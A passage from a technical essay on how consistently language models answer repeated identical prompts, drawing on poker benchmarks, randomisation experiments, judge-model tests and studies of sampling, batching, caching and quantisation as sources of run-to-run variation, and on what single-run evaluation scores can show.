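PokerBench avoids part of the problem through its choice of spots. Zhuang and colleagues took 1,000 spots from before the first shared cards are dealt and 10,000 from later in the hand, kept only those where the solver chose one action more than half the time, and treated that action as the correct answer. GPT-4's action accuracy, the share of spots where it named the correct action, was 65.5%. Its exact match score, which also requires the right bet size, was 53.6%.

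Zhuang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 to obtain each model's most probable answer. The benchmark therefore compares the model's usual action with the solver's, which is a reasonable test of basic judgment but does not measure mixing. In a spot where the solver chooses its main action 55% of the time, a player who mixes perfectly would be marked wrong 45% of the time.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju ran seven models on all 11,000 spots at temperature 0. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had the highest action accuracy, at 59.9%. Sattiraju then applied item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Estimating separate abilities for spots where the right action was to fold, check, call or bet fitted the results much better than estimating a single poker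 ability. For example, Qwen2.5-7B did best of all the models on the calling spots, because it called indiscriminately, and worst on every other kind.

Item-response theory doesn't solve the mixing problem, because it would still count a perfect player's calls as errors in a spot where the best strategy is to call 30% of the time. Sattiraju acknowledges that right-or-wrong scoring loses information about expected value, and proposes scoring each answer by how much expected value it gives up. PokerBench doesn't include the expected value of each action, so scoring answers this way would require solving the spots again.

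Maugin and Cazenave first trained their model on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional player, and it matched his exact action on 80% of a held-out set. They say a score of 100% is "theoretically unattainable". Each answer in that set is whatever he happened to do on one occasion, so this measure can favor a model that always picks his most common action over one that mixes actions as he does. If he raises 70% of the time and calls 30% in the same situation, a model that always raises will match him 70% of the time, while a model that copies his frequencies perfectly will match him only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

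After further training on solver hands, the model matched the solver's exact action 72% of the time, or 78% when bet sizes could differ by up to half a big blind (the game's minimum bet). Maugin and Cazenave attribute the lower score to the solver's finely balanced mixes. In this second stage, they treated the solver's highest-value action as correct. When actions tie in theory, small calculation errors determine which has the highest value, so some of the labels may be close to arbitrary.

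### Card luck is a different source of variation

The GTO Wizard benchmark scores whole hands instead of single decisions. Each model plays 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium. In the March 2026 results, the best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands. GPT-4 lost 136, more than the 65 lost by a program that always folds.

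Scores from whole hands are noisy because a good player can get bad cards for a long time. Provost and colleagues reduce this noise with AIVAT, which estimates how much each card helped or hurt a player and subtracts that amount from the result. These adjustments average zero over all the cards that could have come, so they don't favour either side. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

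Card luck and self-disagreement are separate. Suppose an evaluator replays each deal many times with the deck in the same order and the opponent's responses fixed in advance. The total variance of the results is then the sum of two parts:

variance = variance between the deals' average results + average variance within a deal

Part of the noise in a model's poker score comes from the cards, and it would remain even if the model always made the same choice in the same situation. Another part comes from the model making different choices with the same cards. AIVAT can correct for a player's random moves when the player's action probabilities are known, as they are for GTO Wizard AI. Nobody knows a language model's exact probabilities, so the noise from its varying choices stays in the score.

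Harmless disagreement can also add to this noise. A call with an even chance of winning or losing 100 chips has the same expected value as a fold that wins and loses nothing. A model that switches between them has the same long-run average as one that always folds, but its individual results vary much more.

Provost and colleagues note that their benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponent. To look for frequency mistakes, they charted what the models did with each starting hand, and found that the models varied their actions with the same hand much less than GTO Wizard AI did. Facing an opening bet, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost all the others it played, so a re-raise revealed that it had a very strong hand.

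### What happens when the same spot comes up again?

PokerBench, Sattiraju's reanalysis, *SpinGPT* and the GTO Wizard benchmark do not report how often a model disagrees with itself on repeated runs of identical spots, so none of them provides an estimate of D. The GTO Wizard charts come closest because chip stacks reset before every hand, so the first decision depends only on the player's cards and seat. If a model acts first in half of its 5,000 hands, it gets each of the 169 types of starting hand about 15 times on average, though usually in different suits.

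*Poker Arena* (2026) calculates a mixing score by grouping decisions by betting round and seat, then subtracting the share of the most frequent action from 1. Equilibrium strategies typically score between 0.35 and 0.55. The score doesn't measure self-disagreement, because each group contains many different hands. A player who always raises with the best 40% of hands and always folds the rest would score 0.40 without ever contradicting themselves.

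The best evidence from poker-like games comes from *GENSTRAT*, in which Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 games and scored 66,306 decisions by expected value. GPT-6 Astra lost no expected value on 99.1% of its decisions. The researchers also found that models typically don't randomise as equilibrium play does, and that the strongest model almost always gives the same answer. In these games, an opponent who exploited that predictability would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest, assuming the rest of the model's play followed the equilibrium. The result may not carry over to larger games, since the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third.

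### Can models randomise on purpose?

A model that plays a mixed strategy has to recognise that randomising is right, find the right frequencies and then produce them. Yang (2025) tested the first step in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* In the game, two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7, and secretly pick one to race in each round until they have used them all. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each choice, the software drew a random horse and offered it to the model, so the model only had to decide whether to use it.

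Yang tested five models. The weaker ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, rarely used the random horse under any version of the prompt. The stronger ones used it much more when the prompt stated that random choice was the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong. Against weak opponents, they stopped using it and exploited the opponent's habits, which is sensible play. One reasoning model, o4-mini, guessed the equilibrium without the hint but abandoned it as it reasoned further.

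A weakness of the study is that it measures how often a model picks the suggested horse, which doesn't distinguish deliberate randomising from simply going along with suggestions. The measure would also miss a model that randomised by its own method.

*Do Language Models Mix?* tested newer models on the last step by stating the probabilities in the prompt. It sent each prompt 10 or 40 times in fresh conversations, asking the model to choose one letter with, say, probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. When they reasoned first, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 27B, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time the probabilities were unequal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. Raising the temperature made some answers given without reasoning more varied, but none of the three open-weight models matched the requested frequencies at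 any setting. Random variation in a model's output is therefore a poor substitute for a mixed strategy, because its frequencies need not match the ones the situation requires.

Showing the models their earlier choices made their later choices too regular. Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences when asked for an even split over ten decisions, whereas ten fair coin flips split evenly about a quarter of the time.

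The models matched target probabilities much more closely when they could request a random number between 0 and 1. Their average error across nine targets fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

In matching pennies, the models also had to decide to use the generator. Without it, they usually chose one action even after calculating the equilibrium. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. With the generator available, Claude Haiku 5.5 requested a number in nearly every decision, and an opponent who knew its habits could not have earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4 requested one in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal. Against Gemma 4 and three of the other models, an informed opponent could still have gained about 4% to 14%.

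## How often do models contradict themselves?

The rates of self-disagreement found so far range from under 1% to more than 25% of pairs of runs on questions that don't involve outwitting an opponent. Few studies report D or S directly, but many publish enough data to calculate or bound one of them.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The newest large test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of elementary prompts that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It tested 18 models on questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).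 Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code.

The main score, family pass^4, extends pass^k from single tasks to families. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. The top five all reached 100% on family pass@4, a looser measure that gives credit for solving a family at least once.

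Because all sixteen answers must be right, a model with a 90% chance of answering any given prompt correctly would score only 0.9^16, or 18.5%, almost exactly the weakest model's result. If the score uses the group-counting estimate described earlier, one wrong answer among the six samples leaves only five of the 15 possible groups of four free of errors, so the family gets at most a third of full credit.

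The family score mixes self-disagreement with variants that a model gets wrong every time, but single-attempt accuracy helps to separate the two. Faisal reports a single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so 2.2% of its answers were wrong. The table shows three ways those errors could be distributed, with the family score and S calculated for each.

| Where the errors fall | Family pass^4 | S |
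|---|---|---|
| On every prompt equally, 2.2% of the time | 70% | 0.043 |
| On the same 12 prompts every time, spread over ten families | 93% | 0 |
| On all the prompts in about ten families, 29% of the time | 92% | 0.031 |

The actual score of 92.4% rules out an even spread, so the model's errors must cluster in a small number of families. The score fits either of the other two patterns. The last row gives the highest S that fits both published figures, so two runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same prompt received different grades at most about 3% of the time, and possibly never. The perfect score on the looser measure would show that some runs differed only if that measure required a right answer to each of the four prompts, rather than one right answer anywhere in the family.

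The same reasoning does show that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon sometimes contradicted itself. It scored 80.5% on the strict measure, the lowest of the top five models, whose single-attempt accuracies ranged from 96% to 98%. At 96% accuracy, a model that never varied would miss about 22 prompts and so fail at most 22 families. Gemini 4 Carbon failed the equivalent of more than 26, so it must have answered some prompts correctly on one run and wrongly on another. These figures imply an S between roughly 0.01 and 0.06.

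### Pictures, reasoning and the choice of questions

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. The exam has 316 prompts with a picture, in 79 families, and 228 text-only prompts, in 57 families. Since pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, a picture prompt drew a wrong answer at least twice as often as a text prompt, on average across the models.

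Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets a model recheck a calculation but doesn't help if the model has misread a picture. A breakdown of wrong answers by type can't show whether those misreadings repeat on every run.

The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because its designers looked for questions that models get wrong. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate seed four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one model made an error. The seed also had to be simple to explain, easy for people to solve and surprising when a leading model failed it.

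This filter admits questions that models answer unreliably as well as questions they always get wrong. Five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to make an error. If every model missed a seed 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the seed would have a 64% chance of passing the filter. The exam is therefore useful for finding self-disagreement but a poor basis for estimating how common it is in ordinary use.

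People also get some of these "easy" questions wrong. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, according to Faisal. The best models scored higher on the full set of prompts. The comparison is rough because the raters saw only the seeds, but it makes some of the models' remaining errors look less absurd.

The family scores also have a fair amount of sampling error. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of roughly four points either way. Rojas calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times, which is the right method because related prompts tend to fail together.

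### The same wording and a new wording

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the effects of repeating a question and rewording it. The study used 402 questions from three benchmarks: SimpleQA (short facts), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or well behind the current leaders.

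A language model wrote the rewordings, and other models checked that the meaning had not changed. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97–98% of the pairs they examined. The rewordings are therefore closer to the originals than the variations in Humanity's First Exam are, since those can change the objects in the question.

On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording received different grades 6.6% of the time. That is S in exactly the sense used here, and it needs no conversion. Answers to two different wordings received different grades 17.2% of the time. The gap between the two rates has a simple meaning. If a model answers two wordings correctly with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then:

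chance of different grades across the wordings = average S of the two wordings + (q₁ − q₂)²

For Qwen-3 8B, the squared term averages 0.172 − 0.066, or 0.106. Its square root is 0.33, so the model's chance of answering correctly typically differed by about 33 percentage points between two wordings of the same question. Random variation between runs accounted for less than half of the disagreement that users would see if they each asked the question in their own words.

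Rewording caused more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which answered only about 1% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, S can be at most 0.02, even if the model gives a different wrong answer each time.

Faghih and colleagues also repeated runs with greedy decoding, the equivalent of temperature 0. In 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, one run was still right and the other wrong on the same wording.

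The paper also supplies a convenient way to find S in other people's results. For two attempts, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes add up to twice the average accuracy. Combined with the earlier result that S is the difference between those two chances, this gives:

S = 2 × (pass@1 − pass^2)

An agent that passes 80% of tasks on a single attempt and 74% on both of two attempts therefore has an S of 0.12.

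### Verdicts on fixed material

Judge models that grade stored answers provide further evidence, often from yes-or-no decisions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes the training of a small Tamil language model, includes such a test. The judge was Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, run at temperature 0. It decided whether each reply was usable, meaning correct, complete, in the right script and properly ended.

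The judge graded the same file of 100 items four times. Its verdicts on 18 items varied across the last three passes. Each of those items must have split two to one, so two of its three pairs of verdicts disagreed. That gives a D of 0.18 × 2/3, or 0.12.

Most of this was hidden in the totals, which were 46, 49 and 52 usable replies in the last three passes. The earliest pass found 57. With a D of 0.12, two totals would typically differ by three or four, so the gap of 11 between 57 and 46 is hard to explain by random changes in individual verdicts. Something else about the earliest pass probably differed. The judge saw each reply among those of other models in shuffled order. If that order changed between passes, the inputs were not identical, and the D of 0.12 may include some sensitivity to order.

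Multi-turn items were especially prone to this instability. The judge could call such an item usable only if every turn was usable, so a different judgment on a single turn could reverse the verdict.

Cicek and colleagues tested judgments about research by giving a model each of 719 hypotheses ten times. Consistency was 80.2% for the model tested in 2024 and 86.8% for GPT-5 mini in 2025. Newer models have superseded both. For some hypotheses, the ten answers split five to five, which gives an estimated d of 0.56, about the highest possible when there are two verdicts to choose from.

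The same consistency percentage can correspond to very different values of D, depending on how it is defined. If 86.8% of the hypotheses received ten identical verdicts, D was between 0.03 and 0.07. If 86.8% was the average share of the more common verdict, D was between 0.15 and 0.25. Two studies could therefore report the same "consistency" even if one model contradicts itself several times as often as the other.

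Some results described earlier also set a lower limit on D. If five answers are not all identical, at least four of the ten possible pairs disagree. D was therefore at least 0.22 for the most consistent small model in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* and at least 0.26 for the least consistent. If three verdicts are not all identical, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so D was at least 0.26 for the most reliable judge in *Rating Roulette*.

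### The rates side by side

| Study and model | Decision | Items, runs and settings | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues: GPT-6.2 Astra | Elementary questions | 544 prompts, 6 runs, no search or code | S from 0 to 0.03 | Calculated |
| Kelly and colleagues: Gemini 4 Carbon | Elementary questions | 544 prompts, 6 runs, no search or code | S from 0.01 to 0.06 | Calculated |
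| Faghih and colleagues: Qwen-3 8B | Questions about misconceptions | 102 questions in 7 wordings, 5 runs per wording, temperature 0.7 | S = 0.066 | Reported |
| Faghih and colleagues: older models | Factual and mathematical questions | Repeated runs of one wording, greedy decoding | S from 0.002 to 0.049 | Reported |
| *Agaram 2.5B*: Kimi K3 | Is a reply usable? | 100 items, 3 runs, temperature 0 | D = 0.12 | Calculated |
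| Cicek and colleagues: GPT-5 mini | Verdicts on research hypotheses | 719 hypotheses, 10 runs | D from 0.03 to 0.25 | Calculated |
| *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*: small models | Law school admission questions | 5 runs | D of at least 0.22 | Calculated |
| *Rating Roulette*: most reliable judge | Grading of conversations | 3 runs | D of at least 0.26 | Calculated |

The rates in this table can't be used to rank models, because the number of options alone changes what a rate means. The maximum value of d is 0.5 with two possible verdicts and 0.8 with the five options of a law school admission question. A model that picked at random would therefore look much less consistent on the admission test than when judging whether replies are usable.

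How often a model contradicts itself also depends on how strictly its answers are matched. One prompt in Humanity's First Exam asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order. The right answer is a list of five colours, and one wrong colour makes the whole answer wrong. A model that names each colour correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole list right only 90% of the time. A coarser question about the same sign would produce less disagreement, even if the model identified colours no more accurately.

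Settings can affect how often a model contradicts itself more than the choice of model does. In the matching-pennies game described earlier, reasoning before answering removed nearly all of Qwen3.8 27B's self-disagreement. The rates in the table were measured at different temperatures and with different amounts of reasoning, and no formula converts a rate from one setting to another.

Difficulty also limits how often a model can contradict itself. For a model with average accuracy μ, S can't exceed 2μ(1 − μ), the value it would have if every item were equally hard for that model. At 97.8% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.043. Kimi K3 called about half of the replies usable, so its ceiling as a judge was 0.5. Its D of 0.12 is at least four times GPT-6.2 Astra's S, but it is only about a quarter of Kimi K3's ceiling, while GPT-6.2 Astra may have reached nearly three quarters of its own. The absolute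 rate is more useful for estimating how often users will get conflicting answers. The rate relative to the ceiling is more useful for finding out whether a model's few errors come from fixed gaps in its ability or from chance in a particular run.

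## Why does the same input give different answers?

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, and they stay the same between runs unless the provider replaces the model. If two runs of the same model on the same decision end in different actions, the cause is how the software draws tokens, how the hardware does the arithmetic, or what the server has stored from earlier requests.

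### Sampling and temperature

The most familiar cause is the random draw of tokens, which the temperature T controls. Suppose a model answers a poker spot with a single token and gives 60% to raising and 40% to calling. The software takes each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_a(T) = p_a^(1/T) / Σ p_b^(1/T), summed over all actions b

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16. Raising now has a probability of 0.36/0.52, or 69%, and d falls from 0.48 to 0.43. The table compares this spot with one where the model starts at 95% for raising.

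| Temperature | 60/40 spot: chance of raising | 60/40 spot: d | 95/5 spot: chance of raising | 95/5 spot: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.48 | 95% | 0.095 |
| 0.7 | 64% | 0.46 | 98.5% | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.43 | 99.7% | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 0.33 | over 99.9% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.03 | over 99.9% | below 0.0001 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

As the temperature is lowered, runs stop disagreeing much sooner in spots with a clear favourite than in close ones. At a temperature of 0.3, the model almost always raises in the 95/5 spot, but two runs of the 60/40 spot still disagree a third of the time. The remaining disagreement at low temperatures therefore comes mostly from spots where no action was a clear favourite.

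In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models four-option general knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times at each of three temperatures. Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, gave the same letter at least nine times on 53% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, on 25% at 0.7 and on 11% at 1.0. Its average accuracy fell from 59% to 43%, so temperature affects the score as well as how much it varies. For the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the share of questions answered this consistently fell only from 96% to 87%, and accuracy barely changed.

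### Variation in the reasoning

The formula above applies to a single token. A reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before it names an action, and the software samples each one separately, so most of the variation can arise long before the answer.

Suppose a model can start reasoning about a poker hand in three ways. In 40% of runs, it compares the price of a call with its chance of winning, which leads it to raise. In another 30% it considers the opponent's betting, and in the remaining 30% its seat at the table, and both of these lead it to call. After writing its reasoning, the model assigns 99.9% probability to the action that the reasoning supports. Two runs will still disagree 48% of the time, whereas the probability of the final token alone would suggest 0.2%.

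At temperature 0, the software in this example always picks the most likely opening, which has a probability of 40%, and the model raises on every run. When it samples at temperature 1, the model calls 60% of the time. Always picking the most likely next token can therefore make a model consistently take an action that it would usually not take when sampling.

Reasoning can reduce self-disagreement. If nearly all lines of reasoning end in the same action, D falls, as it did for Qwen3.8 27B in the matching-pennies game described earlier.

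### Rounding and server load

Rounding can explain the differences between runs at temperature 0 described earlier, which sampling can't. Computers store a limited number of digits for each value and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

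A model's token probabilities come from very long sums of this kind. A common explanation for the variation is that the many parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

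The post traces the problem to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU) split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. But a user can't see or control other people's requests, so to that user the output varies at random.

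Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's two most likely next tokens were "know" and "have". In one setup, "know" led 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

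These near-ties have more chances to occur when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, it was 1.71 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed this variation in accuracy for both models. The hardware differed between setups too, so these figures are closer to what two laboratories would see when repeating an evaluation than to what one user would see when asking twice.

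*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of load by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at temperature 0, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems (60%), but the answer changed on only 33, which corresponds to a D between 0.017 and 0.025. Text comparisons are therefore a poor guide to how often decisions change.

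### Making the arithmetic repeatable

*CoRun* (2026) defines a server as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever other requests share its batch and wherever it sits among them. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this with kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical. But a test workload took 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, compared with 26 seconds on the standard version.

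vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, now offer deterministic modes based on this approach. Later work has mostly tried to make them cheaper. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could force its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Its alternative generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in a fixed order and replaces any that don't match. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to response times.

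Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results still vary because the serving software picks a different kernel, or different settings for the same one, as the batch changes. Fixing those choices in advance kept the time per output token at 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

Speed is therefore a weaker reason to accept irreproducible evaluations than it was in 2025, at least for open models. But Xin and colleagues promise identical outputs only if the model, the deployment and the set of choices all stay the same, and retuning their system for a different load can change its output. Evaluators who use a model through a commercial interface can't install any of these fixes.

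### Caching and quantisation

Agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. To avoid repeating work, servers use prefix caching, which stores the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins the same way. Reusing the results is mathematically equivalent to recomputing them, but the additions can happen in a different order.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often caching changes what an agent writes. The test used 80 multi-turn episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which an agent operates simulated software through tool calls. Temperature was 0, the random seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters ran on two serving programs, llama.cpp and vLLM, in ten configurations.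 Each configuration ran all 80 episodes twice with caching on and twice with it off.

With caching off, the second run reproduced the first exactly in all ten configurations, down to the probability of every token. With caching on, many episodes differed from the uncached version, more often when the weights were quantised (stored with fewer bits to save memory). The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp. The second set of figures comes from a more controlled repeat, which averaged over ten random orders of the episodes.

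| Weight format | Cached and uncached episodes differ: first test | Cached and uncached episodes differ: controlled repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% |

These percentages compare a cached run with an uncached one. The news report *Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust* (Voss, 2026) wrongly presents the paper's 75.0% as the chance that an agent differs from its own previous run. That chance depended heavily on what the server had stored. By default, llama.cpp also keeps a second cache of whole conversations. With this cache on, two consecutive cached runs of the 4-bit model differed on 31 of 80 episodes, compared with one episode when it was off. When the second cache was on and an uncached run came between the two cached runs, they differed on 77.5% of episodes.

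The measure is also very strict, because one different token anywhere in about ten requests makes an episode count as different. Patodiya also tested single mathematics questions, and again the text changed far more often than the correctness of the answer. For the 4-bit model, caching changed the text on 45.4% of 500 questions but changed whether the answer was right on only 12 (2.4%). Across all configurations, the cached version was right in 13 such cases and the uncached version in seven, which is too even a split to show that caching makes models better or worse.

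Quantisation could cause more changes by producing more near-ties or by making the rounding differences larger. Patodiya tested this using logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. A gap of 0.1 between the top two logits splits the probability between those tokens about 52.5 to 47.5, and a gap of 3 splits it about 95 to 5. The share of tokens with a gap below 0.1 was about 0.6% in every format, but caching typically changed the gap by 0.028 at 16 bits and by 0.16 at 4 bits. In the 4-bit model, the top token changed at 19 of the 42 positions where the gap was below 0.1, and at none of the 8,038 where it was above 3.

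A further control suggests that the amplification comes from the arithmetic rather than the coarser weights. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file and ran them on the 16-bit kernels, divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. The amplification may therefore be specific to llama.cpp, the only program on which the study tested quantised models. Larger commercial systems may also behave differently.

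### Model changes behind the same name

Cloud companies may also introduce new or retrained versions of a model under its existing name without announcing them, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Updates to drivers and software libraries can alter outputs too. OpenAI's interface has offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each response that helps users track such changes, but the company promised only "mostly consistent" results.

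Unlike the other causes, a version change separates earlier runs from later ones. Suppose a model passes a task 90% of the time before an update and 60% afterwards. Two runs from before the update get different grades 18% of the time, and two from after it 48% of the time, for an average of 33%. One run from each side gets different grades from the other 42% of the time. The gap between 42% and 33% is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 change in the pass rate, as it was for two wordings of one question.

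Evaluators can look for this excess by repeating a fixed set of spots every week or so. When measuring D, they should finish all the runs on a spot within a short period and record the exact model version, the date and any fingerprint. If the runs stretch over a month, the result may combine one model's disagreement with itself and the difference between two models.

### Why a repeatable answer can still be fragile

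Deterministic settings guarantee that D is zero, so a zero is not evidence that the model had good grounds for its choice. Suppose a model answers a poker decision in one token, with a 50.1% probability of raising and 49.9% of calling. At temperature 0 on a batch-invariant server, it raises every time. If changing "10 chips" to "ten chips" in the prompt lowers the probability of a raise to 49.8%, the model calls every time instead. With sampling, the same edit would have changed its behaviour in about three runs out of a thousand.

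In a paper replying to Thinking Machines Lab, Joshi and colleagues claim that "deterministic inference kills" and argue that one fixed output per prompt hides a model's uncertainty. In their tests, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording or order changed, and some dangerous outputs appeared only when the model was sampled many times.

This is a good argument against judging a model by one output at temperature 0, but a weak one against repeatable arithmetic. If the software samples tokens using a recorded seed, a batch-invariant server will reproduce the same draws. Xin and colleagues did this at temperature 1 and reproduced all 512 sampled answers exactly under different loads. An evaluator can therefore give the model the same decision many times to see how its choices vary, and still replay any run.

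Deterministic settings are most useful for tracing causes. An engineer can replay a failure, or change one part of a harness and know that any new output came from that change. But a new output doesn't prove that the change was relevant to the decision, because when two options are nearly tied, almost any edit could change which one the model picks. If two supposedly deterministic runs of the same prompt differ, something outside the prompt has changed, such as a leftover file or a new model version.

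A result that repeats on one system may not hold on another. When Patodiya reset the cache before each test, the 4-bit model gave the same text every time for each of the 100 mathematics questions, both with caching and without it. But the cached and uncached texts differed on 43 of the questions.

An evaluator needs the probabilities to find out how close a decision was. If the model answers in one token and the interface reports token probabilities, a single request is enough to calculate d. If the model reasons first, the evaluator has to sample many runs. Sampling at a higher temperature can make this a stricter test. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, the answers that Llama-3-8B gave at least nine times out of ten were right 81% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 94% at 1.0, although far fewer answers met that threshold at 1.0.

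## What can a score from a single run show?

Many agent scores still come from one run per task. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (October 2026) used a single run on four of its five benchmarks. *Maco-RL* (November 2026) averaged over three runs on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The disagreement rates S and D limit what we can learn from a single run.

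### How far the score moves from run to run

If an agent passes a spot with probability q, its result there is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result is q(1 − q), which is half the spot's S. The score is the average of N such results. If the runs on different spots are independent, repeating the evaluation on the same spots gives scores with a standard deviation of:

run noise = √(S / (2N))

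The table gives run noise in percentage points.

| S | 100 spots | 500 spots | 2,000 spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 (the maximum) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

About 95% of single-run scores fall within two standard deviations of the agent's long-run average. An agent with an S of 0.20 that averages 60% on 100 spots can therefore score anywhere from 54% to 66% on a single run.

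*The test your agent never took*, a blog post by the evaluation platform company LayerLens, compares two recorded runs of Qwen3.7 Max on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%. Between the runs, 32 tasks went from fail to pass and 21 from pass to fail, so S was about 0.106. The formula gives run noise of 1.0 points for each score and 1.5 points for the difference between them (√2 times as much), so a gap of 2.2 points is not unusual. LayerLens acknowledges that some of the changed results may come from faults such as timed-out requests.

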